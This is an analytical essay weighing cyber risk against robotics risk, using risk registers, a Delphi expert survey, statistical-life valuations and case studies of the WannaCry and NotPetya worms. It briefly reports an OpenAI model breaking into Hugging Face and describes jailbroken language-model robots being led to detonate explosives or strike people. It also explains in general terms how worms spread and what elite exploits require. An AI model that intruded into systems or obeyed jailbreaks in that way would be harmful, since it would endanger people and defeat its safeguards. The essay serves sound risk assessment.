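# Are digital attacks as dangerous as robots? Comparing the severity of cyber risk and robotics risk

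## What is being compared and how severity is measured

Cyber risk is the danger from attacks on computer systems and from those systems failing on their own. Robotics risk is the danger from machines that act in the physical world under software control. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) affect both, since an AI can write malicious code and steer a machine. People who worry about AI disagree over which risk deserves more attention. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, an essay on robots run by large AI models, describes a physical body as "an AI risk amplifier", because it gives a misused or badly behaved model direct access to the world. The opposing view is that code is worse, since it copies itself easily and can reach anything on a network.

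### The two sides and their overlap

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to disrupt, damage, spy on or control computer systems through software or networks. Attackers often get in with an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner did not allow. Ransomware locks data or systems, and its operators demand payment to restore them. A worm copies itself automatically from machine to machine, as NotPetya did inside company networks in 2017.

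Some digital disasters have no attacker. If thousands of organisations run the same program, a shared fault, such as one flaw or bad update, can make all their systems fail in the same way at once. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which introduces the country's public list of serious threats, includes a new entry for "digital resilience failure". The entry draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and the guide groups this risk with accidents rather than cyberattacks.

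A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under software control. This includes driverless cars, drones, factory arms and humanoids. Embodied AI is an AI system that acts in the physical world through a machine it controls. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one.

Cyber risk and robotics risk overlap, which complicates the comparison. Someone who breaks into a car's software and steers it into a wall has carried out a cyberattack and caused a robot accident, because the first term describes how the harm started and the second describes how it reached the victim. Robots belong to a wider class, cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson stress that such systems stack several layers of software and hardware, and that each layer adds to the risk. Actuarial Post's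 *Insuring physical AI* also raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that a shared fault could cause simultaneous losses at many firms whose robots depend on one operating system or supplier.

Power grids and water plants are also cyber-physical systems, but they are hardly robots in the ordinary sense, so it seems most natural to count attacks on them as digital harm. Hacked robots need a separate category, because counting them entirely as digital harm or entirely as robotic harm would decide part of the comparison in advance.

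### Three questions

"Are digital attacks as dangerous as robots?" can mean at least three things:

- Which has done more harm so far? Accident reports, death records and estimates of losses bear on this, with all their gaps.
- Which has the worse plausible disaster in the next few years? Here the evidence is scenarios, near misses and expert judgement.
- Which matters more if an AI escapes human control? There is no record to consult. Much depends on whether the AI would still need people to run power stations and repair machines, or could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI and machines could maintain themselves and grow in number with no human labour.

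An answer to one of these questions may not answer another. If malware has killed very few people, for example, that would settle a good deal about past harm, but it would be little help in judging a future attack on a national grid, and almost no help in judging whether an AI with no robots could hold on to power. Much of the disagreement on this subject seems to come from people answering different questions.

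### Four measures of harm

Harm from code and harm from machines come in different forms, so a single number hides too much. Four measures cover most of what matters:

- Deaths. These are the clearest measure when a machine strikes a person, and a harder one when a hospital loses its computers and a patient dies days later.
- Economic loss: destroyed property, lost output, and the cost of repair. Estimates depend heavily on how far down the supply chain the analyst follows the damage.
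- Speed, or the time between the first failure and most of the damage. It determines whether anybody has a chance to step in.
- How far the harm can be undone. A company with good backups can rebuild its files. Nobody can bring back the dead, or make a stolen secret secret again.

Deaths and financial losses are the standard measures of severity. Speed and reversibility get less attention, but regulators do use them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists high velocity and difficulty of reversal among the features that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses to identify systemic risks.

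The UK register's scenario for an attack on water infrastructure illustrates several of the measures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, an intruder plants destructive malware in a water company's control systems, and the company can no longer see or control its own equipment. Recovery could take several months. The scenario's impact is rated "moderate", which corresponds to up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. So officials already treat a cyberattack as potentially deadly, though on a far smaller scale than a pandemic.

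### Severity, probability and the tail

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens. Probability is how likely it is to happen. The UK government scores them separately, and its guide shows why. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a nationwide power failure both have the top impact score, "catastrophic". The pandemic has a likelihood of 5 to 25% over five years, while the power failure is a low-likelihood event. Someone who asked only how bad each would be could not tell them apart. (For malicious acts, including cyberattacks, the assessors look only two years ahead, because such threats change faster.)

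The register's scores describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once assessors have set aside highly unlikely extremes. That is sensible for deciding how many generators to buy, but it leaves out the extremes that matter most to people worried about civilisation-scale disasters.

Tail risk is the risk from rare events far larger than the typical one. For example, one hypothetical hazard kills 1,000 people every year, while another has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million. Both kill an average of 1,000 people a year, but the second has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of causing no deaths in a century. A historian would most likely find 100,000 deaths from the first and none from the second, and might conclude that the second was harmless.

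This is a reason to be careful with the record on both sides. A short history with few deaths is weak evidence against a large tail, particularly in tightly connected systems, where, as Chin explains, small failures can interact and cause a disproportionately large collapse. It is not evidence for a large tail either, and arguing for one requires showing how an extreme event would happen.

### The 2025 Delphi study

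*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to put numbers on severe AI harms. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

The experts considered 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030, rating only those they felt qualified to judge. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show their uncertainty. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas, such as infrastructure, privacy or democratic norms. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and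 companies carry on as they are and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures.

The panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from what Saeri and colleagues label "weapons & cyberattacks" was 21.0% with business as usual and 12% with countermeasures. Only "dangerous capabilities" was higher, at 21.5%. When all 272 experts chose up to three top concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. The 95% interval around the 21.0% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, but it describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the true probability could easily lie outside it.

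The number may be too high. Only 84 of the experts claimed expertise in this category, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. According to the study's discussion of its limits, subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though with much stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. However, the panel finished before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mentioned the break-in alongside the results. Some of the panel might give the cyber part a higher figure today.

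None of the 24 risks isolates robots, which is a bigger problem for this comparison than calibration. The weapons and cyberattacks category combines malware with autonomous weapons and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Robot accidents have no entry of their own, and the nearest fit is probably "lack of capability or robustness", which also covers a chatbot giving bad financial advice. As a result, robots come up under different risks in the experts' written comments. One comment mentions deaths in self-driving cars under the devaluation of human effort, and another cites drone warfare in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities.

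Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories may have hidden important distinctions, and say that a finer breakdown would have asked too much of the participants. That is reasonable, but it limits what can be concluded from the 21%. A catastrophe from cyberattacks alone, or from deliberate use of autonomous weapons alone, cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from the whole category, so the figure is only an upper limit on how likely the panel thought either was. Nearly all the concern could be about malware, or about engineered pathogens, and almost none about drones, or the reverse. The study also leaves out ordinary robot accidents and human-written malware in which AI plays no part.

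Other classifications separate cyber risk from robotics risk. An earlier UK register listed the Cabinet Office's *Malicious drone incident* scenario separately from its cyber entries. A future survey could make a similar distinction.

### What a million deaths is worth in dollars

The Delphi threshold also counts a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as the same level of severity. This matters a great deal for the comparison because it is not clear that the two are close to equal.

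Governments have a standard tool for converting one into the other. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That happens to be the current American figure: the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Then:

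1,000,000 deaths × $14.2 million = $14.2 trillion

$14.2 trillion ÷ $100 billion = 142

So the death threshold is about 142 times as high as the money threshold, and $100 billion corresponds to about 7,000 deaths.

This conclusion hardly depends on the exact value of a life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) told analysts to test a low value of $5.2 million, which still leaves a 52-fold gap. The two thresholds would match only at $100,000 per life. A better objection is that regulators designed the tool for decisions about small risks, such as whether a road needs a barrier, and not for mass death. But accounting for this would probably widen the gap, because a million deaths in one disaster would also damage families, institutions and economies in ways the multiplication leaves out.

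Such a gap is avoidable, as two other definitions set thresholds for human harm and financial damage that are much closer to equivalent. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, the 2023 UK register associated "catastrophic" with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage.

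| Definition of catastrophic | Deaths | Money | Deaths at $14.2 million each | Deaths ÷ money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $0.71 billion | 0.7 |
| UK register, 2023 | 1,000 | tens of billions of pounds | $14.2 billion | about 1 or less |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $14.2 trillion | 142 |

The Delphi gap was originally even wider. Saeri and colleagues first set the money threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testing, partly because some existing harms already cost more than that each year. The higher threshold still did not make clear whether to count a single event or five years of accumulated losses. At least one panellist read it as $20 billion a year and wrote that cyberattacks already exceed it. Most of the panel cannot have agreed, because the average was 21% rather than close to 100%.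 The same panellist thought such attacks "likely recoverable" with preparation, and compared them to earthquakes in places that have learned to rebuild. Recoverability could have almost no effect on the severity ratings, because the scale includes reversibility only for environmental damage.

The study's one-in-five chance of catastrophic harm covers financial losses as well as deaths, although Axios opened its report by describing harm "that could kill millions", and some of the experts may have had that in mind. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody. A drone attack that killed 50,000 people would reach only "severe" on the deaths scale, although the official American valuation puts those lives at $710 billion. Because digital attacks can reach the top category through financial losses alone, a comparison with robots has to report deaths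 and dollars separately before combining them.

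## What a physical body adds to harm and what it limits

Whether harm comes in deaths or in dollars, its size depends on how many people or systems an event reaches, how much each one suffers, and how much of the damage people can later repair. A simple model combines these:

total harm = targets reached × harm per target × (1 − share restored)

Suppose an attack wipes computers that each hold $10,000 worth of work, and backups restore 90% of it. The lasting harm is $1,000 per computer. A death is permanent, so at the American valuation of $14.2 million, one death equals the lasting harm to about 14,200 of these computers. An attack that wiped 200,000 of them would do about as much lasting harm as 14 deaths, or 141 deaths without backups.

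These inputs are hypothetical, and the model is crude. Harm per target is not constant, because a grid can cover for one failed power station but perhaps not for ten on the same night. Restoring a company's files does not undo the week it spent closed, so lost time should count as irreversible damage. Speed affects how many targets are hit, since a slow event may end before it reaches them all.

The model is still useful because a physical body has opposing effects on severity. It tends to raise the harm per target and lower the share restored, but also to reduce the number of targets.

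### Copying software and building robots

Writing malicious software can take months of skilled work, but copying it costs almost nothing. A worm runs on its victims' computers and uses their electricity, so it can spread without its author's equipment. By contrast, somebody has to build, charge, transport and repair each robot.

According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, infected roughly 200,000 computers in about a day in May 2017. At the third-quarter pace, manufacturers would need around three years to ship that many humanoids.

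Other counts of humanoids differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research reports just over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a still higher number from another Chinese industry body. Even 40,000, doubled to cover a full year, is well under half of WannaCry's total.

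Estimates for 2025 are closer together. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids (Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and the research firm IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). IDC also put the year's revenue at about $440 million, which works out to roughly $24,000 per robot. At that price, 200,000 humanoids would cost almost $5 billion.

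Producing and maintaining robots at scale is difficult as well as expensive. The largest maker of humanoids, the Chinese company AgiBot, had produced 20,000 by September 2026. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company describes supply chains, quality control, delivery and long-term maintenance as entirely separate challenges from getting a prototype to work in a lab.

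The gap may not last. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a similar forecast of 500,000 from Smart Analytics Global. A single year's shipments would then be about two and a half times the number of computers WannaCry infected.

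The comparison also understates the risk from robots in two ways. First, humanoids are a small share of all robots, which include factory arms, drones and driverless cars. Second, WannaCry took over 200,000 computers that had already been built and sold, and someone who hijacked existing robots wouldn't have to build them either. The security specialist Schneier mentions in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* that Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars in 2015 to fix a software vulnerability. That is seven times the number of computers WannaCry infected, although it is the number of vulnerable cars, not the number attacked. So the cost of manufacturing mainly limits an attacker, or an AI, that needs new robots.

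### Injury and repair

A physical body has its largest effect on the harm done to each target. Schneier compares a crashed computer that loses a spreadsheet with a crashed pacemaker that kills its owner. Similar programming errors could cause both crashes, but the outcomes differ because of what each computer controls.

With physical equipment, both the flaw and the damage to the victim are also often harder to repair. Makers of ordinary software can release a product with bugs and fix them quickly, but makers of aircraft and medical devices have to get the design right before anyone uses it, because mistakes can kill people. Schneier argues that these two approaches clash once a dangerous machine runs on ordinary software. Some medical systems cannot receive security updates because an update would invalidate their government approval, and owners of some digital video recorders can update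 them only by buying new ones. Tesla, by contrast, sent a security update to all its Model S cars overnight in September 2016, though Schneier wonders what new vulnerabilities the remote update feature creates.

A recent scoring system gives similar results. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates seven types of AI agent, meaning AI systems that can plan and act with some independence. It scores each type from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. The physical type covers driverless cars, surgical robots and industrial equipment. The table compares it with the two types of software agent that have higher total scores.

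| Dimension | Physical agents | Tool-using agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reach (access to other computer systems) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Blast radius (scale of potential harm) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility (3 = irreversible or cascading) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority (what the agent may do) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for all twelve dimensions | 23 | 25 | 28 |

Physical agents are the only type that scores 3 for blast radius, reversibility or action authority, and they have the lowest possible score for system reach. This pattern is roughly what the harm model predicts.

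The totals deserve little weight. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as illustrative, and three of the twelve dimensions concern data handling, which tends to raise software's scores. Without those three, physical agents would overtake tool-using agents, 19 to 18. The blast radius scale is also coarse. Anything "enterprise-wide or public-facing" gets a 3, so a car that might hit a few pedestrians can score the same as software that might halt an entire company. The framework puts all three types in its highest risk tier regardless of their totals, because a single 3 is enough.

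### Place, visibility and force

A robot can only hurt people where it is. It needs energy, it takes time to travel, and a locked door or a flight of stairs may stop it. People can usually see it and get out of the way, and police or soldiers can disable it. Schneier makes the same point about burglars, saying that a homeowner only has to worry about the ones who live close enough to bother, while a network's owner has to worry about the best attacker in the world, whose tools everyone else can then use. After the person behind a large attack in October 2016 published its code, a dozen tools based on it appeared within a week.

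Destroying a robot also removes one source of harm for good, whereas deleting one copy of a worm does nothing to the others. (If the robot's behaviour came from a shared fault or a malicious update, other robots may have it too.)

These limits protect people less when a machine is already close to them. A car can hit a pedestrian within a second or two, too quickly for anyone to step in, and a care robot in a bedroom is already near the person it cares for. Being able to see a robot also protects people only partly, because they can tell little from its appearance about what its software will make it do.

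### Whether a body is the right dividing line

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the lawyer Calo (2015) makes the best-known case for treating robots as different from the internet. Calo's definition of a robot excludes a laptop with a camera, because it does not act on the world, and a remote-controlled car, because its driver does the processing.

Calo concedes that bullets already cause physical harm at a distance, but robots add programming. Code can come from a corporate lab or a teenager's bedroom, and it interacts with other code and with sensor data in ways that are very hard to predict. A small difference in software can make two otherwise identical robots behave radically differently. Robots therefore combine "the promiscuity of data with the capacity to do physical harm". By promiscuity, Calo means that digital information spreads with few natural barriers.

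In the harm model, this claim means that a robot could have the reach of software and do as much harm per target as a heavy machine. It seems right for connected robots that people already own, but much less convincing where each additional robot has to be built in a factory.

Calo is mainly interested in what the law should do. American courts have often refused compensation for lost data under the economic loss doctrine, which restricts claims for purely financial harm. The doctrine does not restrict claims for physical injury, and courts have let people sue when faulty software hurt them. Calo therefore expects the legal bargain that protected the young software industry to come under strain as its products start to injure people.

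Balkin's (2015) reply, *The Path of Robotics Law*, rejects the idea that robots have "essential qualities." Computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. Balkin thinks the deeper issue is that machines are programmable and interactive, which can cause physical, emotional or financial harm. Physical injury stands out to lawyers partly because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other kinds of digital harm. The features that matter can also change with use. Thirty years earlier, people might have said a mobile phone's essential feature was making calls away from home.

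The stock market is Balkin's best counterexample, and it is enough to refute the strong claim that severe harm requires a body. Trading algorithms have no body, but they could destabilise securities markets, and Balkin points out that this can be catastrophic without physical harm.

Balkin is asking which categories the law should use, so his argument is a weaker reason to ignore bodies altogether. A category can be a poor foundation for legal rules and still help us judge severity. Governments can close an exchange, cancel trades and compensate investors, but they have no comparable remedy for a pedestrian who has been crushed.

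Balkin also raises the possibility, which the harm model leaves out, that robots could change how willing people are to use force. A government might replace soldiers with robots because it loses less public support when robots are destroyed than when soldiers die. If that made wars easier to start, robots could increase total harm even if each one were no deadlier than the soldier it replaced.

Schneier (2016) argues in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* that people are building a robot the size of the world without realising it. Thermostats, cameras and phones collect data, computers in the cloud decide what to do with it, and motors, valves and switches carry out the decisions, so together these parts already sense, think and act. The robot has no single body, owner or goal, and Schneier does not suggest that it is conscious.

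The worldwide network of devices is an exception to the limits on robots because it has no single location, and Schneier notes that people can only switch off small pieces of it. An attacker who controlled enough of its motors and valves could cause physical harm in many places at once, and the police would have no single place to surround. "Robot" is a loose term for this network, since a distributed collection of devices with many owners cannot pursue a plan the way one machine can.

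### What a body adds to the risks of AI

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic list of these risks. It sorts them into four groups and discusses how each differs from the risks of "virtual" AI, which has no body.

| Type of risk | Virtual AI | What a body adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Causes injury only indirectly | Direct injury, either deliberate or accidental |
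| Informational | Leaks personal data and gives false answers | Sensors that move around homes and public places |
| Economic | Replaces some mental work | Replaces physical work, including growing food and building shelter |
| Social | Discriminates, and makes blame hard to assign | A biased or mistaken decision can injure someone immediately |

Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of virtual AI. A household robot that repeats propaganda does what a chatbot can already do, though perhaps more persuasively because its owner trusts it. The clearest harm that a body adds is direct injury. Some of their examples are mundane. A humanoid might not understand that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table, and a group of robots stuck in a traffic jam might run someone over while trying to get out. Training in simulation makes such accidents more likely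 because simulations never quite match the real world.

Jailbreaking is more relevant to the comparison with cyber risk. It means getting an AI model to ignore its safety rules, often just by wording a request cleverly. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robots run by language models inherit this weakness, so a malicious user could get one to detonate explosives or deliberately collide with people. A jailbreak is only text, so it spreads as easily as any other text. The same words that get a chatbot to write something dangerous might also make a robot move dangerously. This is probably the best current example of the combination Calo had in mind.

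The list has no estimates of deaths or losses, so it does not show how large any of these harms could become. It also mostly excludes military and police robots, where deliberate killing is most likely. It is evidence that a body adds new ways to cause harm, but only weak evidence that embodied AI is more dangerous overall.

### Substitutes for a body

A physical body probably isn't the main thing that makes an attacker dangerous, because attackers can cause physical effects without a robot.

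Software without a body can still act physically by using people. Calo imagines a room with a projected human figure that talks to visitors through speakers. Its program has access to a line of credit and can order takeaway food, which a cook and a courier are paid to make and deliver. Calo thinks it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that such a system acts on the world. An AI that hired or deceived people would also be acting through them. Human helpers already have hands, vehicles and sometimes keys to the building, but they are slower than software and can refuse, ask questions or call the police.

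Images on a screen can sometimes cause physical harm without a robot. Flashing lights can trigger seizures, and Calo cites a 2008 news report about hackers who attacked epilepsy patients through their computers. Calo also describes a colleague who dropped and broke a phone because an exterminator's advertisement made a spider seem to run across it.

The other substitute is equipment that is already online. An attacker doesn't need a robot to turn off a house's heating if the thermostat is connected to the internet, and the same reasoning applies to cars, pacemakers and power plants. In some attacks, the equipment's physical function hardly matters because the attacker only wants its internet connection. In October 2016, an attacker used webcams, routers and video recorders (millions of devices, by Schneier's account) to overwhelm Dyn, a company that provided a critical service to many large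 websites, and Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went offline.

However, online equipment can only do what its designers built it to do. A hacked thermostat cannot move around a building, and a hacked car is of little use inside one. A general-purpose robot would help an attacker most when the target is offline and no person will help, for example in opening a cabinet in a locked plant room and cutting a particular cable. It would add very little to an attack on a bank, or on a water company whose pumps already take commands over a network.

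Few of today's humanoids are likely doing anything that demanding. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, research and data collection made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global, however, found more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a robot that performs at a theme park could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

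## How malicious code spreads and how AI changes the risk

Because a worm costs almost nothing to copy, the main limit on its damage is usually how many machines it can get into.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how much AI could add to this danger. It focuses on worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. Other worms have clogged networks, stolen secrets or, in the case of Stuxnet, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, but Halstead and Righetti think data-damaging worms could do the most economic harm.

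### How a worm spreads

One part of a worm spreads it from machine to machine, and another, the payload, does the damage when it arrives. The spreading part searches for machines with a particular flaw, breaks into the ones it finds and leaves a copy on each. Every copy then starts searching too.

Early growth is therefore exponential. WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours, a pace at which one infection becomes roughly 1,000 in 12 hours and a million in 24. Growth slows once most of the vulnerable machines already have the worm. A simple model, similar to those for infectious diseases, is:

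new infections per hour = infected machines × machines each one tries per hour × share of those still vulnerable

The share of computers that are vulnerable affects both how far and how fast the worm spreads. Suppose 90% of owners fix the flaw before the worm appears. The worm then has a tenth as many potential victims, and each copy finds them a tenth as often, so a doubling time of 1.2 hours becomes 12 hours. That might give people time to disconnect their machines. But the model assumes that copies search at random. Real worms also search the local network, where computers often run the same software, so a badly maintained company can still lose nearly all its computers.

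### Why powerful exploits are scarce

Worms used to be easy to make. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers. ILOVEYOU, which reached about 50 million computers in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. Most of these worms arrived by email and ran only if someone opened an attachment.

Software companies responded, with Microsoft introducing better email filters and regular patches (updates that fix flaws). In 2004 it made patching the default for Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. In the dataset of major worms that Halstead and Righetti use, only WannaCry and NotPetya date from after 2009.

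Both worms used what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits. An elite exploit has to meet four conditions:

- It works without the victim clicking on or opening anything.
- It lets the attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker an administrator's powers or greater ones.
- It works against software on more than 10 million systems.

Brokers who resell such exploits to governments pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for one, whereas a payload that encrypts or wipes files typically sells for about $1,000. Lone hackers are so numerous that if they could write elite exploits, the price would probably collapse.

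The events of 2017 support the same conclusion, because both worms appeared within about ten weeks of a leak of elite exploits from the US National Security Agency (NSA). But they also show that an exploit alone is not enough to produce a destructive worm. Anyone could download the leaked code, and survey respondents estimated that the world has around a million hobbyist hackers and 10,000 to 100,000 professionals working alone. Some of them would surely have enjoyed causing chaos. Yet states built both worms, and one of those states made serious mistakes. Halstead and Righetti accept that the remaining steps could still stop less skilled attackers, particularly when patches will make an exploit useless within months. But they think an AI that could write elite exploits would probably be good at those steps too, because both depend on general coding ability.

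Some of their reviewers doubted that a destructive worm needs an elite exploit. An attacker might instead combine several weaker exploits, or build a worm that uses AI to change its own code as it spreads. If they are right, the danger could arrive before AI can write elite exploits.

### WannaCry

EternalBlue was the most important of the leaked exploits. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year developing it, and the agency used it to spy for at least five years. It exploited flaws in an old Windows file-sharing system, and about 400 million computers were vulnerable.

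A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and North Korean hackers released WannaCry on 12 May.

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. The hackers encrypted the computers' files and demanded payment, apparently to raise money for North Korea, but their payment addresses received only about $250,000. They had no way to match a payment to a particular computer, so paying was unlikely to recover a victim's files.

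A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the damage by accident. Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry checked whether a web page existed at a certain gibberish address, and if one did, the copy left the files alone. About seven hours into the attack, Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, which activated this kill switch. Nobody outside the group behind WannaCry knows for certain why the check was there, but Hutchins suspects that WannaCry got out before its developers had finished it.

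The security firm Kryptos Logic claims that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The number of computers protected would be lower, since the same computer can be infected several times.

### NotPetya

Russian military hackers released NotPetya on 27 June 2017, during the conflict with Ukraine. They infected Ukrainian organisations by compromising M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of the country's firms used. NotPetya then spread with EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to enter others, including some that were patched against the exploits.

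Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya spread only inside an organisation's own networks. That kept most of the damage in Ukraine, but many foreign companies had offices there. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and from that computer the worm reached networks around the world. It nearly wiped all of Maersk's data. An important backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. NotPetya also hit many companies in Russia.

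The worm displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, because nobody could decrypt the files even after payment. A Ukrainian official said it wiped 10% of the country's computers and that half of those were beyond recovery. Halstead and Righetti estimate about 670,000 infections worldwide, three quarters of them in Ukraine. The Ukrainian count comes from one anonymous security expert, so it could be far from accurate.

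### What the two worms cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of NotPetya's cost that explained its method. In that study, Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared firms in those companies' supply chains with similar firms outside them, and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. The supply-chain firms, which the worm may never have infected, bore 80% of it.

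The figure could be too high, because a customer who cannot buy from one firm may buy from a rival or wait a few weeks. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. Including Ukraine would raise it to roughly $17 billion.

A cruder method gives a much smaller number. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. That is around $1,100 for each of the 500,000 Ukrainian infections. Scaling this up for richer countries, in proportion to income per person, produces a world total of only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary", and Halstead and Righetti give them less weight. They settle on about $10 billion, and on a cost per infection of about $17,000. (Dividing $10 billion by their count of infections gives closer to $15,000, a small difference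 beside the other uncertainties.)

They infer WannaCry's cost partly from NotPetya's:

230,000 infections × $17,000 = about $4 billion

This is an upper limit, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and victims could sometimes recover their files. Another estimate extrapolates from the £6 million that WannaCry cost English hospitals to about $1 billion worldwide, using several very subjective assumptions. Together, these estimates give a range of $1 billion to $4 billion, which may be too narrow. Halstead and Righetti also mention a cruder extrapolation, which assumes that the whole world economy suffered losses in proportion to those of the English health service and gives a range of $4.4 billion to $68 billion. But the health service was one of the best-known victims, so it probably isn't representative.

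NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in economic losses, equivalent to about 700 deaths at the American value of a statistical life. That is a large disaster, but well below the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The estimates cover only economic losses, not harm to patients.

### How much worse they could have been

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done far more damage. A kill switch stopped WannaCry, NotPetya's developers kept it inside company networks, and computer owners had weeks before the attacks to install a patch that blocked EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti estimate what would have happened in 2017 without these limits.

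| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours, with no kill switch or patches | $6 billion after 2 more hours, $210 billion after 8, $3.9 trillion after 13 | Growth never slows, and every infection costs the same |
| The whole world loses 0.5% of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion | Rests on the finance minister's claim |
| The worm destroys 5% of the world's computers, which cost $500 each to replace | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
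| Three scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | The worm arrives by email, and parts of the method are unclear |

The third estimate seems to contain an arithmetic error. Five per cent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, and at $500 each they would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion. The corrected figure is closer to the other estimates.

The trillion-dollar figures are not believable. As a worm spreads, it has fewer new machines to infect, and people start unplugging computers. Costs also grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have to close, so losing the other 90% adds less to the cost. Even in the worst Lloyd's scenario, the worm encrypts around 73 million computers, at a cost of about $2,600 each. Halstead and Righetti therefore estimate that a worst-case version could have done roughly $100 billion in damage.

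Doing that much damage would probably be harder today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected. Modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine suddenly contacting thousands of others, so it may catch a worm that nobody has seen before. An attacker would also probably need to chain three or four exploits to get the control that EternalBlue gave on its own. Halstead and Righetti therefore use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion for the damage from a major worm now, and treat the top of that range as a rough ceiling. It is hard to know how well these defences would work against the best attackers, since much of the evidence is secret.

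### The GovAI survey

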